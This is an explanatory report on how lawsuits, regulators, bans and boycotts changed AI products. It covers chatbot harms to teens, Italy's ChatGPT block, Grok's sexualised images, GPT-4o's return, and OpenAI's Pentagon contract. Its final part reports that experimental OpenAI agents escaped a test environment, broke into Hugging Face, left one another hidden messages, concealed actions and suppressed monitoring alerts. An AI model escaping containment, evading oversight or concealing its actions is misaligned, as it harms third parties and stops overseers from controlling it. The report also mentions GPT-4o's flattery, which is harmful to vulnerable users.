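Kentucky's lawsuit against Character.AI shows how these cases can inform the public. An unredacted version, published in October 2026, quotes conversations from 2025 in which chatbots allegedly encouraged users to harm themselves or stop eating. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, could not reproduce this behaviour in a test after the company added safeguards. One reporter's test is consistent with an improvement but is weak evidence that the problem is gone.

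States have since sued OpenAI as well. Florida did so in June 2026, and eight more followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They filed separately but used the same outside lawyers, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found long identical passages in the complaints. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public its products were safe when they were not. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent and of designing ChatGPT to make users dependent on it.

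The eight states suing OpenAI filed in different courts, so the company has to defend itself in many places at once, and if one judge dismisses a case, the others continue. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) points out that all but one of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, and that the group is much smaller than the 42 who sued Meta in 2023. It also says that the states' consumer protection strategy had already won $942 million from Meta.

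Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay $18 billion and add stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram, according to the Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The settlement ended a trial over social media addiction and resolved claims by nearly every state. OpenAI therefore has good reason to take the new cases seriously, although its products work differently from social media and the states have yet to prove their claims. The Associated Press also noted that all the incidents in the complaints may predate ChatGPT for Teens. That could help OpenAI defend its current product, but not its earlier conduct.

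Private lawsuits have also multiplied. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that 33 of them were before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco by December 2026. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026, after OpenAI had introduced parental controls and age prediction. His father says the family never worried about ChatGPT. If so, they had no reason to look for parental controls, which help only families who already suspect a problem.

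According to Moen, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury by 25 October 2026. So far the companies have changed their products because a court might find them liable.

### Why Section 230 offered less protection

Social media companies have long relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information someone else provided. If a stranger posts a message on Instagram encouraging a teenager to harm himself, the teenager's parents can't ordinarily sue Meta as though it had written the message.

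Section 230 doesn't protect a company that is responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information at issue. When a teenager asks a chatbot a question, the company's own model writes the answer, and there is usually no other person who could be the author. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have both said it was not meant to cover this kind of AI.

A company could still argue that Section 230 protects it because its model only rearranges what other people wrote or, in Character.AI's case, because users designed the characters. Such arguments may work when a chatbot quotes a web page word for word, but they are much weaker when it writes a new reply to a particular child. Character.AI and Google relied mainly on the First Amendment in the Garcia case, which settled without a ruling on the limits of Section 230.

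OpenAI has a different defence in San Francisco. It argues that product liability law doesn't apply because ChatGPT is a service. The families want it treated as a product because they could then win by proving that a defect caused harm, even if OpenAI had been careful. If it is a service, they would generally have to show that OpenAI was careless. The families point to design choices, such as making the chatbot emotionally intimate, that resemble defects more than professional advice. Either way, they have to prove that ChatGPT contributed to the harm, which is difficult when a teenager may have been struggling for many other reasons.

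### What became law

California passed the first major statute in response to these cases. Senate Bill 243, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to companion chatbots, which give humanlike answers and can meet a user's social needs over many conversations. Operators must have and publish a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm and for referring users at risk to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. It must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content.

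People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, plus legal costs. Families have no such right under Senate Bill 53. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

The law requires less than some companies have since done. Character.AI has effectively banned companion chatbots for minors, but the law does not, nor does it require every user to prove their age. On the day he signed it, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept children away from companion chatbots unless the operator could show that the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of certain harms. He objected that the bill might amount to a total ban. Companies that were willing to change their own products had still lobbied against it.

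There is still no comparable federal law. Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act the day before Character.AI's announcement, but Congress does not appear to have enacted it. The bill would require age verification, ban AI companions for minors, and impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots solicit sexual conduct from minors. Child safety rules have nevertheless fared better in Washington than other AI rules. When President Trump asked in December 2025 for a federal law to override state AI laws, he exempted those that protect children.

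### Privacy, age checks and lost support

Some people who wanted more protection for children objected to the new safeguards. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several families suing Character.AI, called the ban on open-ended chat a "good first step" but told Nolan in 2025 that the company hadn't explained how it would check ages while protecting privacy. She also worried about how suddenly losing a chatbot would affect teenagers who had become emotionally dependent on it.

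The privacy objection is serious because keeping children out requires a company to learn something about everyone's age, and identity documents are valuable to thieves. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers may have obtained about 70,000 users' identity photos, which it had collected partly to check ages. Age prediction avoids asking most people for documents, but it analyses how they use the service, which is also intrusive. A reasonable compromise is to ask for proof only when the prediction is disputed and delete it afterwards. But teenagers registered as adults will get through if the prediction works as badly as it did in the institute's test.

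Parental alerts raise a similar problem. A teenager may confide in a chatbot because the trouble is at home, and an alert to an abusive parent could put them in danger. Limiting alerts to emergencies reduces that risk, but parents then hear about fewer problems. The company has to choose between these harms without knowing much about the family.

The loss of support is harder to judge because so many teenagers use these products. Common Sense Media found in July 2025 that 72% of American teenagers had tried AI companions and over half used them regularly. Some may find it easier to practise a difficult conversation with a chatbot than with a person, or to admit to it that they are lonely. Character.AI limited daily use gradually, which gave its young users some time to adjust, but less than four weeks is short for someone who depends on a daily conversation.

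Supporters of the ban can reply that a chatbot is poor support if it fails when a teenager most needs it. ChatGPT's missed crisis referrals are a good reason to doubt that it can provide that support, but they don't show that a lonely teenager would be better off with nothing. Jain also complained that the ban left the design that fosters dependence in place for everyone over 18.

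## Bans, boycotts and the loss of a product's market

A country that blocks a chatbot takes away the company's users in that country the same day, while a lawsuit can take years to cost the company anything. Angry customers, and performers whose voice or face a product uses, can also threaten its market. The company can keep or regain its market by making a change.

A company that could lose a market has good reason to look for the cheapest change that would prevent the loss. Suppose a country brings in $5 million a month and its regulator wants a reliable age check that costs $2 million to build. The company would be better off building the check than losing the market. But if the regulator will accept a box in which users type their age, which costs almost nothing, the company will probably build that instead.

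### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data. ChatGPT had suffered a data breach ten days earlier. The Garante based the order on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which lets a company process personal data only on certain legal grounds, such as consent, a contract or a "legitimate interest".

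The law firm Clifford Chance (2023) matched the Garante's objections with the relevant legal requirements. The Garante objected that OpenAI gave people no privacy notice, had no adequate legal basis for training on their data, and ran a chatbot that sometimes gave false answers about people. It also objected that OpenAI did nothing to check users' ages, although its terms excluded children under 13.

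In response, OpenAI itself blocked ChatGPT in Italy, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Sam Altman wrote that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government (The Decoder, 2023). OpenAI's managers met the Garante by video on 5 April and soon asked it to lift the order. The Garante's second order, *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), set nine conditions, seven of which OpenAI had to meet by 30 April to get ChatGPT back online. The table combines two similar conditions about objecting to training.

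| Condition | Deadline | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how training uses personal data, including data about people who don't use ChatGPT | 30 April | Published an information page |
| Let people object to training on their data | 30 April | Added an online form and a setting that keeps conversations out of training |
| Correct false personal data, or delete it if correction is impossible | 30 April | Offered deletion and warned that it might be unable to make corrections |
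| Show the privacy notice before registration | 30 April | Linked to it from the home page and a welcome screen |
| Stop citing a contract as the legal basis for training | 30 April | Cited its legitimate interests instead |
| Ask for users' ages and turn minors away | 30 April | Asked users to confirm that they were over 13 and, if minors, had a parent's consent |
| Submit a plan for real age verification | 31 May | The Garante later penalised it for having no such system |
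| Run an information campaign in the Italian media | 15 May | The Garante later penalised it for not running one |

ChatGPT returned on 28 April, 29 days after the original order. OpenAI said it had "addressed or clarified the issues" (Chan, 2023, *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators' privacy demands*). There is little doubt that pressure from the Garante caused the changes, since they closely followed its list and OpenAI last updated its privacy notice the day before the block ended. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI also made many of the changes across Europe.

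The new rights were useful, but outsiders could check only part of them. Lewis Silkin (2023), another law firm, confirmed that the link to the objection form worked but couldn't tell what OpenAI did with an objection. It was also unclear whether OpenAI had lawfully collected the data it had already trained on, or would delete that data on request. A child could pass the age check by giving a false answer.

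The deadlines made a large difference. OpenAI did most of what the Garante wanted before ChatGPT could return, but according to the Garante, OpenAI never ran the media campaign due two weeks afterwards. The Garante could have imposed another block, but by lifting the first one it had given up its best means of pressure.

In December 2024, Italy's privacy watchdog announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI ($15.6 million, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*). A court in Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) summed up Europe's enforcement record as "One Fine, Zero Survivors".

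The court never decided whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR, a company with a recognised European base answers mainly to the authority in that country. According to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), Ireland's authority recognised OpenAI's Irish company in February 2024, nine months before the Garante decided on the fine. The Garante should therefore have handed the case to the Irish authority, which will presumably take it up. So far, the four-week block has changed ChatGPT more than three years of legal proceedings have.

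### Grok's images of real people

xAI's chatbot Grok is built into X, the social network that Elon Musk also controls. In late December 2025 large numbers of users began replying to photographs of women with requests such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok posted the altered pictures in public. The French nonprofit AI Forensics analysed more than 20,000 Grok images and found that over half showed people in "minimal attire" and that 2% of the people appeared to be minors, according to Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*.

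Governments reacted within days. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026 and Malaysia did so the next day, the first countries to block it (Ng and Tarigan 2026). The British prime minister, Keir Starmer, said all options were on the table. On 12 January Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation into X (Ofcom 2026). California Attorney General Bonta announced another investigation on 14 January, hours before X published its main restrictions.

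| Date | Restriction | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January | Grok's account on X makes images only for paying subscribers | X's own image-editing button, and Grok's website and app |
| 14 January | Grok's account on X stops putting real people in revealing clothes, even for subscribers | Private requests to the chatbot |
| 14 January | X blocks such images of real people in places where they are illegal | Everywhere else |
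| By 19 March | Only subscribers can use the image tool on Grok's website and app | Anyone willing to pay |

Official pressure almost certainly caused the January restrictions. They came during the blocks and investigations, and X limited one of them to places "where it's illegal", which suggests it was thinking about legal risk. Indonesia and Malaysia are probably small markets for xAI, so the risk that Britain or the EU would block Grok too may have mattered more. The Philippines blocked Grok on 16 January but lifted the block five days later, when xAI promised to remove certain tools. Malaysia and Indonesia had restored access by 1 February.

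Reuters tested the restrictions as soon as X announced them. Nine reporters gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, often adding that the person had not consented. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January (82%) and 29 of 43 in late January (67%). ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly identical requests every time.

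The fall from 82% to 67% could be chance, given so few requests. But Reuters found that Grok's public account was no longer producing the earlier flood of images. The restrictions made the abuse less visible and probably less common, but anyone could still make the pictures in private and post them elsewhere. Rival chatbots' refusals show that xAI could have done much more.

Desmarais (2026) reported that a think tank found nudity or sexual activity in most of the user-made Grok content it examined in mid-January. That is weaker evidence than the Reuters test, because a sexual image may show an invented person or someone who consented. But Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that in June the magazine Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website. Guides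 to bypassing the restrictions were circulating openly. In a filing before SpaceX went public, the company, which owns xAI, had estimated Grok's legal risks at more than €460 million.

The official investigations have moved slowly. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated in October, describes a case that is still open and now covers only X's duties over illegal content. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and can ask a court to block the site. But it has no legal power to investigate the separate Grok service for producing illegal images, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. X's restrictions didn't cover that service either.

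The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a case on 26 January under the EU's law on large online platforms. The case was still undecided in December, when *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) pointed out that none of the three annual risk reports X had filed mentioned Grok. One of the reports rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item".

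### The European ban

The scandal probably also changed European law. The Commission proposed a package of amendments to the AI Act in November 2025, before the outcry (ComplexDiscovery, *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools*, 2026). One of the members who steered the package through the European Parliament later said he was proud that Parliament had "fought for the ban" on tools that undress people in photographs (European Parliament, *AI Act*).

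The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It covers AI systems made to produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) explains that the ban also covers systems that companies put on the EU market without reasonable safety measures against such images. The rule on safety measures matters most for Grok, because xAI could say that it built a general image tool that users misused.

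Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule when it hadn't enforced the one it had. She is right that a ban does little without enforcement. Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still available in the EU on 3 December, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reported that 81 members of the European Parliament had warned the week before that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban. One day is too soon to judge the new rule, but it does apply to the companies that supply these tools, including small ones that the law on large platforms doesn't reach.

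### Performers and families against OpenAI

In May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated a talking version of ChatGPT, and many listeners thought one of its voices, Sky, sounded like the actress Scarlett Johansson, who had played an AI companion in the film *Her*. Johansson said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had asked her to voice ChatGPT in September 2023 and that she had declined. Her lawyers sent OpenAI two letters asking how it had made the voice, and the company withdrew Sky within a week of the demonstration.

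OpenAI said Sky was another actress speaking in her natural voice, and The Washington Post reported that the company had hired her before it approached Johansson. Johansson may therefore have had a weaker legal case than many people assumed. But Altman had posted the single word "her" on the day of the demonstration, which would have been awkward to explain in court. ChatGPT also had four other voices, so OpenAI had less to lose by dropping Sky than by defending it.

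The dispute over Sora, OpenAI's video app, led to broader rules. When OpenAI launched the new version on 30 September 2025, copyright owners had to opt out if they didn't want their characters to appear. Three days later, Altman promised them controls closer to an opt-in system. In mid-October, after users made crude videos of Martin Luther King Jr., OpenAI paused depictions of him at his estate's request. It also said that representatives of recently deceased public figures could ask it to stop depicting them.

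Living people already had to opt in before Sora could use their likeness, but it still produced videos of the actor Bryan Cranston without his consent. On 20 October OpenAI, Cranston, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several talent agencies announced stronger safeguards. OpenAI had a commercial reason to listen because it wanted studios and performers to license material to it. The rules for dead people remained weaker, since their families had to find out about the videos and then object. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was closing Sora, which left little time to see how well the safeguards worked.

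### The return of GPT-4o

Pressure from customers can also work against safety. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, an older model, from ChatGPT's menu. Many users were furious, some because they had built their work around GPT-4o and others because they had come to treat it as a friend and found GPT-5 cold. The next day Altman said that paying subscribers could have GPT-4o back.

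OpenAI had good reasons to move people off GPT-4o. In April it had withdrawn an update that made the model flatter users and agree too readily, and it had trained GPT-5 to do less of this. A model that agrees with everything is pleasant to talk to, but it can reinforce a user's delusions or suicidal thoughts. On 26 August, less than three weeks after Altman's promise, Adam Raine's parents filed a lawsuit over conversations with GPT-4o.

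The users still had a fair complaint, because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o without warning when some of them had come to depend on it. OpenAI could have addressed that complaint with a few months' notice and some help with the change, without keeping the model indefinitely. But users wanted a product they liked back, and OpenAI stood to lose subscriptions if it refused. The people whom GPT-4o might harm had no comparable way to make themselves heard.

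OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, although that was probably hundreds of thousands of people. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision.

### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

Two weeks later OpenAI faced a boycott over a Pentagon contract. The Pentagon had wanted to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic had refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks that night.

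OpenAI seemed to many people to be profiting from a rival's refusal. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on 28 February as on the day before. Anthropic's Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps. Dozens of OpenAI employees had already signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's limits. On 2 March Altman admitted the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy" and announced new wording.

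The original text allowed "all lawful purposes" and ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which seemed to allow some constrained monitoring. Under the amended text, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The amendment also covers personal data that the government buys from commercial brokers, which matters because American agencies can often buy information they would otherwise need a warrant to collect. OpenAI said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency could not use its services without a separate modification to the contract.

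Lawyers disagreed about how much protection this gave. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government contracts law at George Washington University, had observed that the original excerpt gave OpenAI no independent right to forbid a lawful use. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the amended language "weasel words". The word "intentionally" could allow surveillance that picks up Americans while targeting someone else, and the clause refers to existing law, which the government's own lawyers interpret first.

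A contract term binds the government, and OpenAI could end the agreement over a breach. The company also said it would run the models on its own cloud systems, keep its safety filters and involve security-cleared staff, so it would not depend on the wording alone. The new wording on surveillance is an improvement, but outsiders can't verify that the Pentagon follows it, because they can't see how it uses a classified system and OpenAI published only excerpts of the contract.

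The amendment did much less about weapons. The contract bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned a few days after the amendment and said that surveillance and lethal autonomy had deserved more deliberation. OpenAI's critics got one agreement changed, as the Google employees who opposed Project Maven had, but unlike those employees they did not get the company to give up the work.

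A government can also close a developer's market. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not offer them again until 1 July. An executive order in June had expressly stated that it did not create a licensing requirement, but an analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes the result as a licensing system in practice. No other outsider has shown that it can take a frontier model off the market within a day. This power would be dangerous if officials used it to punish a company for its politics or its safety limits.

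### Speed, scope and staying power

These companies moved fastest when they only had to undo a decision. OpenAI took one day to promise to restore GPT-4o and three days to rewrite part of its Pentagon contract. But it took 17 days to get ChatGPT back online in Italy after the Garante set its conditions, because it had to write notices and build forms. Italy's order was more forceful than the complaints about GPT-4o but took far longer to satisfy, so speed is a poor measure of how strong the pressure was.

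How widely a developer changed its product depended largely on who else could make the same demand. Before OpenAI had a recognised European base, any EU national authority could have followed the Garante's example, so it made sense to change ChatGPT across Europe. X had less reason to restrict Grok where the images were legal. Johansson could object only to the Sky voice, which was all OpenAI withdrew, but the studios, unions and estates in the Sora dispute could together affect much of the material the app used.

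Whether a change lasted depended on whether the outsider could still apply pressure. The countries that blocked Grok lifted their blocks within about three weeks, and sexual deepfakes were still on its website in June. The countries could have waited for independent testers to repeat the Reuters requests, or restored the chatbot first and its image tool only after the tool passed testing. The Garante could have made OpenAI run the media campaign before letting ChatGPT return.

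## Outside discovery of OpenAI's agent intrusions

In July 2026, experimental AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of the AI hosting company Hugging Face. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using software tools. OpenAI had never released these agents, so outsiders couldn't inspect them the way reporters could test Grok, which was open to anyone. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and told the public before OpenAI realised that the agents were its own.

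### From the break-in to the admission

OpenAI was testing how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that the company never meant to release, could find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities, and it relied on an isolated test environment to contain them. The agents escaped and went looking for the answers to their tests. Between 11 and 13 July they took passwords and access keys from Hugging Face, ran code on its servers and downloaded four private collections of code. The research model did most of the damage.

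Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole attack, but that the company didn't know which model was behind it. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement. Its staff first tried to analyse the more than 17,000 recorded actions with commercial AI models, but the models refused to help because their safety filters couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to a freely downloadable model that they could run themselves.

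The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. On Sunday 19 July one of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged strange activity on the company's network, which at first seemed unrelated. On Monday OpenAI staff found Hugging Face access keys among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the keys, and its investigation had turned up the address of an OpenAI server. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI admitted responsibility on Tuesday 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's announcement.

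Most of these dates come from OpenAI's technical report, published in late August. The California Attorney General describes the discovery less generously, writing that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm without outside help on 19 July, six days after the attack ended, but OpenAI needed Hugging Face's evidence to understand what had happened. Hugging Face might well have traced the server to OpenAI anyway, so OpenAI had a strong reason to come forward quickly.

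### Who found each incident

The Hugging Face attack was one of a series. The table covers the main incidents that had become public by November 2026.

| Incident | Who found it | When OpenAI knew | When the public learned | What prompted disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents leave one another messages on an internal system, May | A team at OpenAI | About 26 May | 5 August | OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack |
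| Agents take over an internal server, from 26 June | OpenAI's security staff | First alert 27 June, full extent 5 July | 5 August | The same investigation |
| Agents break into Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | Hugging Face's announcement and evidence |
| Agents attack OpenAI's own network, 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring tool | 19 July | Details in late August | OpenAI's technical report |
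| Six cases of concealment, unauthorised uploads and similar behaviour, from October 2025 | OpenAI | Before mid-September | 16 September | A new voluntary disclosure process |
| A research model gains limited internet access, September | OpenAI, apparently | By 20 September | By 23 October | OpenAI's account of its second pause |
| Agents in internal use prove able to suppress monitoring alerts | OpenAI | By early October | Early October | OpenAI's own report |
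| Incidents involving a German wiki, an Australian Medicare statistics site and US government sites | OpenAI and third parties | Probably after the Hugging Face attack | By November | Probably the closer scrutiny that followed the attack |

OpenAI's staff noticed most of these incidents first, but the public heard about none of them until after Hugging Face spoke publicly. OpenAI's researchers described the May and June activity at a security conference in Las Vegas on 5 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). That was about ten weeks after the company's staff first saw the messages.

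An independent researcher also traced the agents' activity back to May. OpenAI's timeline supports this. It shows that the agents used other people's exposed access keys to create material on Hugging Face's site on 26 May. The company says it has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack. Its earliest record of an agent leaving a file on the internal system is from 20 April.

Reporters published part of the story before OpenAI did. According to Smith's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face*, Reuters reported that the attack ran from 11 to 13 July and that OpenAI took several more days to connect it with its agent. OpenAI told Reuters that the story contained "several inaccuracies" but didn't identify any. Reuters may have got other details wrong, but OpenAI's August report gave the same dates for the attack and confirmed that the company didn't connect it with its agent until 20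 July.

The other intrusions are harder to date. The California Attorney General's complaint attributes their discovery to "OpenAI and third parties" together, and describes attacks on informational websites and on foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information. The description of the databases probably covers the Australian site, which concerns the country's public health insurance scheme. But a site that publishes statistics may not hold patients' records, so the name alone doesn't establish how serious that intrusion was.

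### What OpenAI did when only OpenAI knew

OpenAI's handling of the internal takeover in June and July gives some idea of how it would have behaved without outside attention. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents in a cybersecurity test. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after the server failed, they found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it.

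OpenAI took the server offline, tightened access and reported the flaw to the software's maker. It restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and the agents reached the internet again the next day. OpenAI didn't pause its training or tell the public.

The comparison with what came later is imperfect, because the June agents had done most of their damage inside OpenAI and the leaders in charge of incident response hadn't yet understood that the agents were working together. A company can reasonably treat an internal fault as less urgent than an attack on somebody else. But the early July response suggests that OpenAI normally repaired such faults and carried on, even when its models had taken over part of its own network.

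Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted another finding from the August report, that OpenAI's training may have accidentally rewarded some of the behaviour that led to the attack. In one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe their surroundings for weaknesses. If training did reward this behaviour, repairing the server would not have been enough to fix the problem.

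### Inquiries in Washington and Australia

After the July disclosures, fifty-one House Democrats sent letters about the incidents, Australia began an inquiry, and the Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation and made formal demands of OpenAI. Lawmakers were also stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to an article on Rep. Lieu's official website.

The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry was the most dangerous of the three for OpenAI because the company could ignore the letters from Congress but not the Commission's demands. Australian officials have an obvious interest in a government health site, but a company in California holds most of the evidence.

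California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was in a stronger position than any of them because he had signed the agreement a year earlier that let OpenAI restructure. He said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", as quoted in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He announced a formal investigation in August, served a subpoena at the end of September and sued on 16 November.

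According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No journalist or watchdog group had been able to get that total. Bonta also accuses the company of stonewalling by answering his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has worked constructively with his office, and a court hasn't yet decided who is right.

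### California's two claims

Because Senate Bill 53 didn't cover the attack, Bonta had to use older and more general laws.

Bonta's first claim is public nuisance. In California, a public nuisance is something that harms health or interferes with the use of property or the enjoyment of life for a whole community or a considerable number of people. The usual examples are physical, such as factory smoke drifting over a town, and a court can order whoever is responsible to remove the cause. Bonta argues that OpenAI creates a nuisance by developing and testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, because any computer connected to the internet could be the next target. If a judge agrees, the court can order OpenAI to change its practices without waiting for another victim.

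Bonta has to persuade a court that a risk spread across the whole internet is a substantial and unreasonable interference with the public's rights, which is difficult because most Californians never noticed the attack. American courts disagree about how far nuisance claims can extend. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous. Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a comparable judgment against an opioid maker in 2021, ruling that nuisance law doesn't cover the sale of a lawful product. The California precedent helps explain why Bonta stresses what OpenAI knew, writing that the company had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

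The second claim rests on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta says OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, when in fact it missed or ignored signs that the agents had escaped. He doesn't have to show that any customer lost money.

This looks like the easier claim to prove, since a court can compare OpenAI's assurances with its records. OpenAI has already helped his case by acknowledging in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that before the attack it hadn't monitored every training run and test in which models could use tools. Much will depend on the exact wording of its earlier promises, since a promise of "robust monitoring" is looser than a promise to watch every test.

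The law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. The maximum would be $200,000 if it counted 80 incidents, but $250 million if it counted 100,000 customers who had relied on misleading statements. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he objects to, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). For a company of OpenAI's size, a court order on how it tests models would probably matter more than the money.

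### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. He cited the technical and independent reports, the stronger safeguards and the new system for identifying misbehaviour as evidence of an "extensive and transparent effort".

He was right that OpenAI wasn't alone. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. Meta disclosed in August that a model it was developing had hacked a third party. OpenAI's agents broke through the barriers on their own, whereas someone had mistakenly given Anthropic's models internet access, and an outside testing company had set up Meta's test wrongly.

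The comparison helps OpenAI most on the nuisance claim, where a court may ask what a reasonable developer would have done, although a whole industry can be careless. It helps less on the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own tests, because Anthropic's and Meta's accidents have no bearing on that.

OpenAI had switched off safeguards, which Bonta presents as reckless. OpenAI says it had to do so to measure the models' real abilities and decide what protection they needed before release. This is a good argument, because testing a model that refuses every dangerous request would reveal little about what someone who stole it could do with it. But a model without its safeguards needs stronger containment, and OpenAI restarted its tests two days after finding that agents had taken over one of its servers.

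Security experts have said that basic precautions could have prevented many of these incidents. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Axios that models had improved faster than the company expected, but that there were also "things internally that we can change and improve".

### The first pause

OpenAI took its first measures within hours or days. On 20 July it blocked the type of test that had led to the attack. It also halted research in which its most advanced models could run code or reach the internet, then let each project resume only after checking it. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model responsible.

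On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had gone further and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

OpenAI also set a new rule that its monitoring system should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. That is a lot for a company short of computing power, and it is the best sign that the change was substantive.

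OpenAI's two stated reasons for slowing down were the attack and a forthcoming model, Astra. On 7 August the company had concluded that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework, so it would have needed tighter security that month even without the attack on Hugging Face.

### A disclosure process with a slow lane

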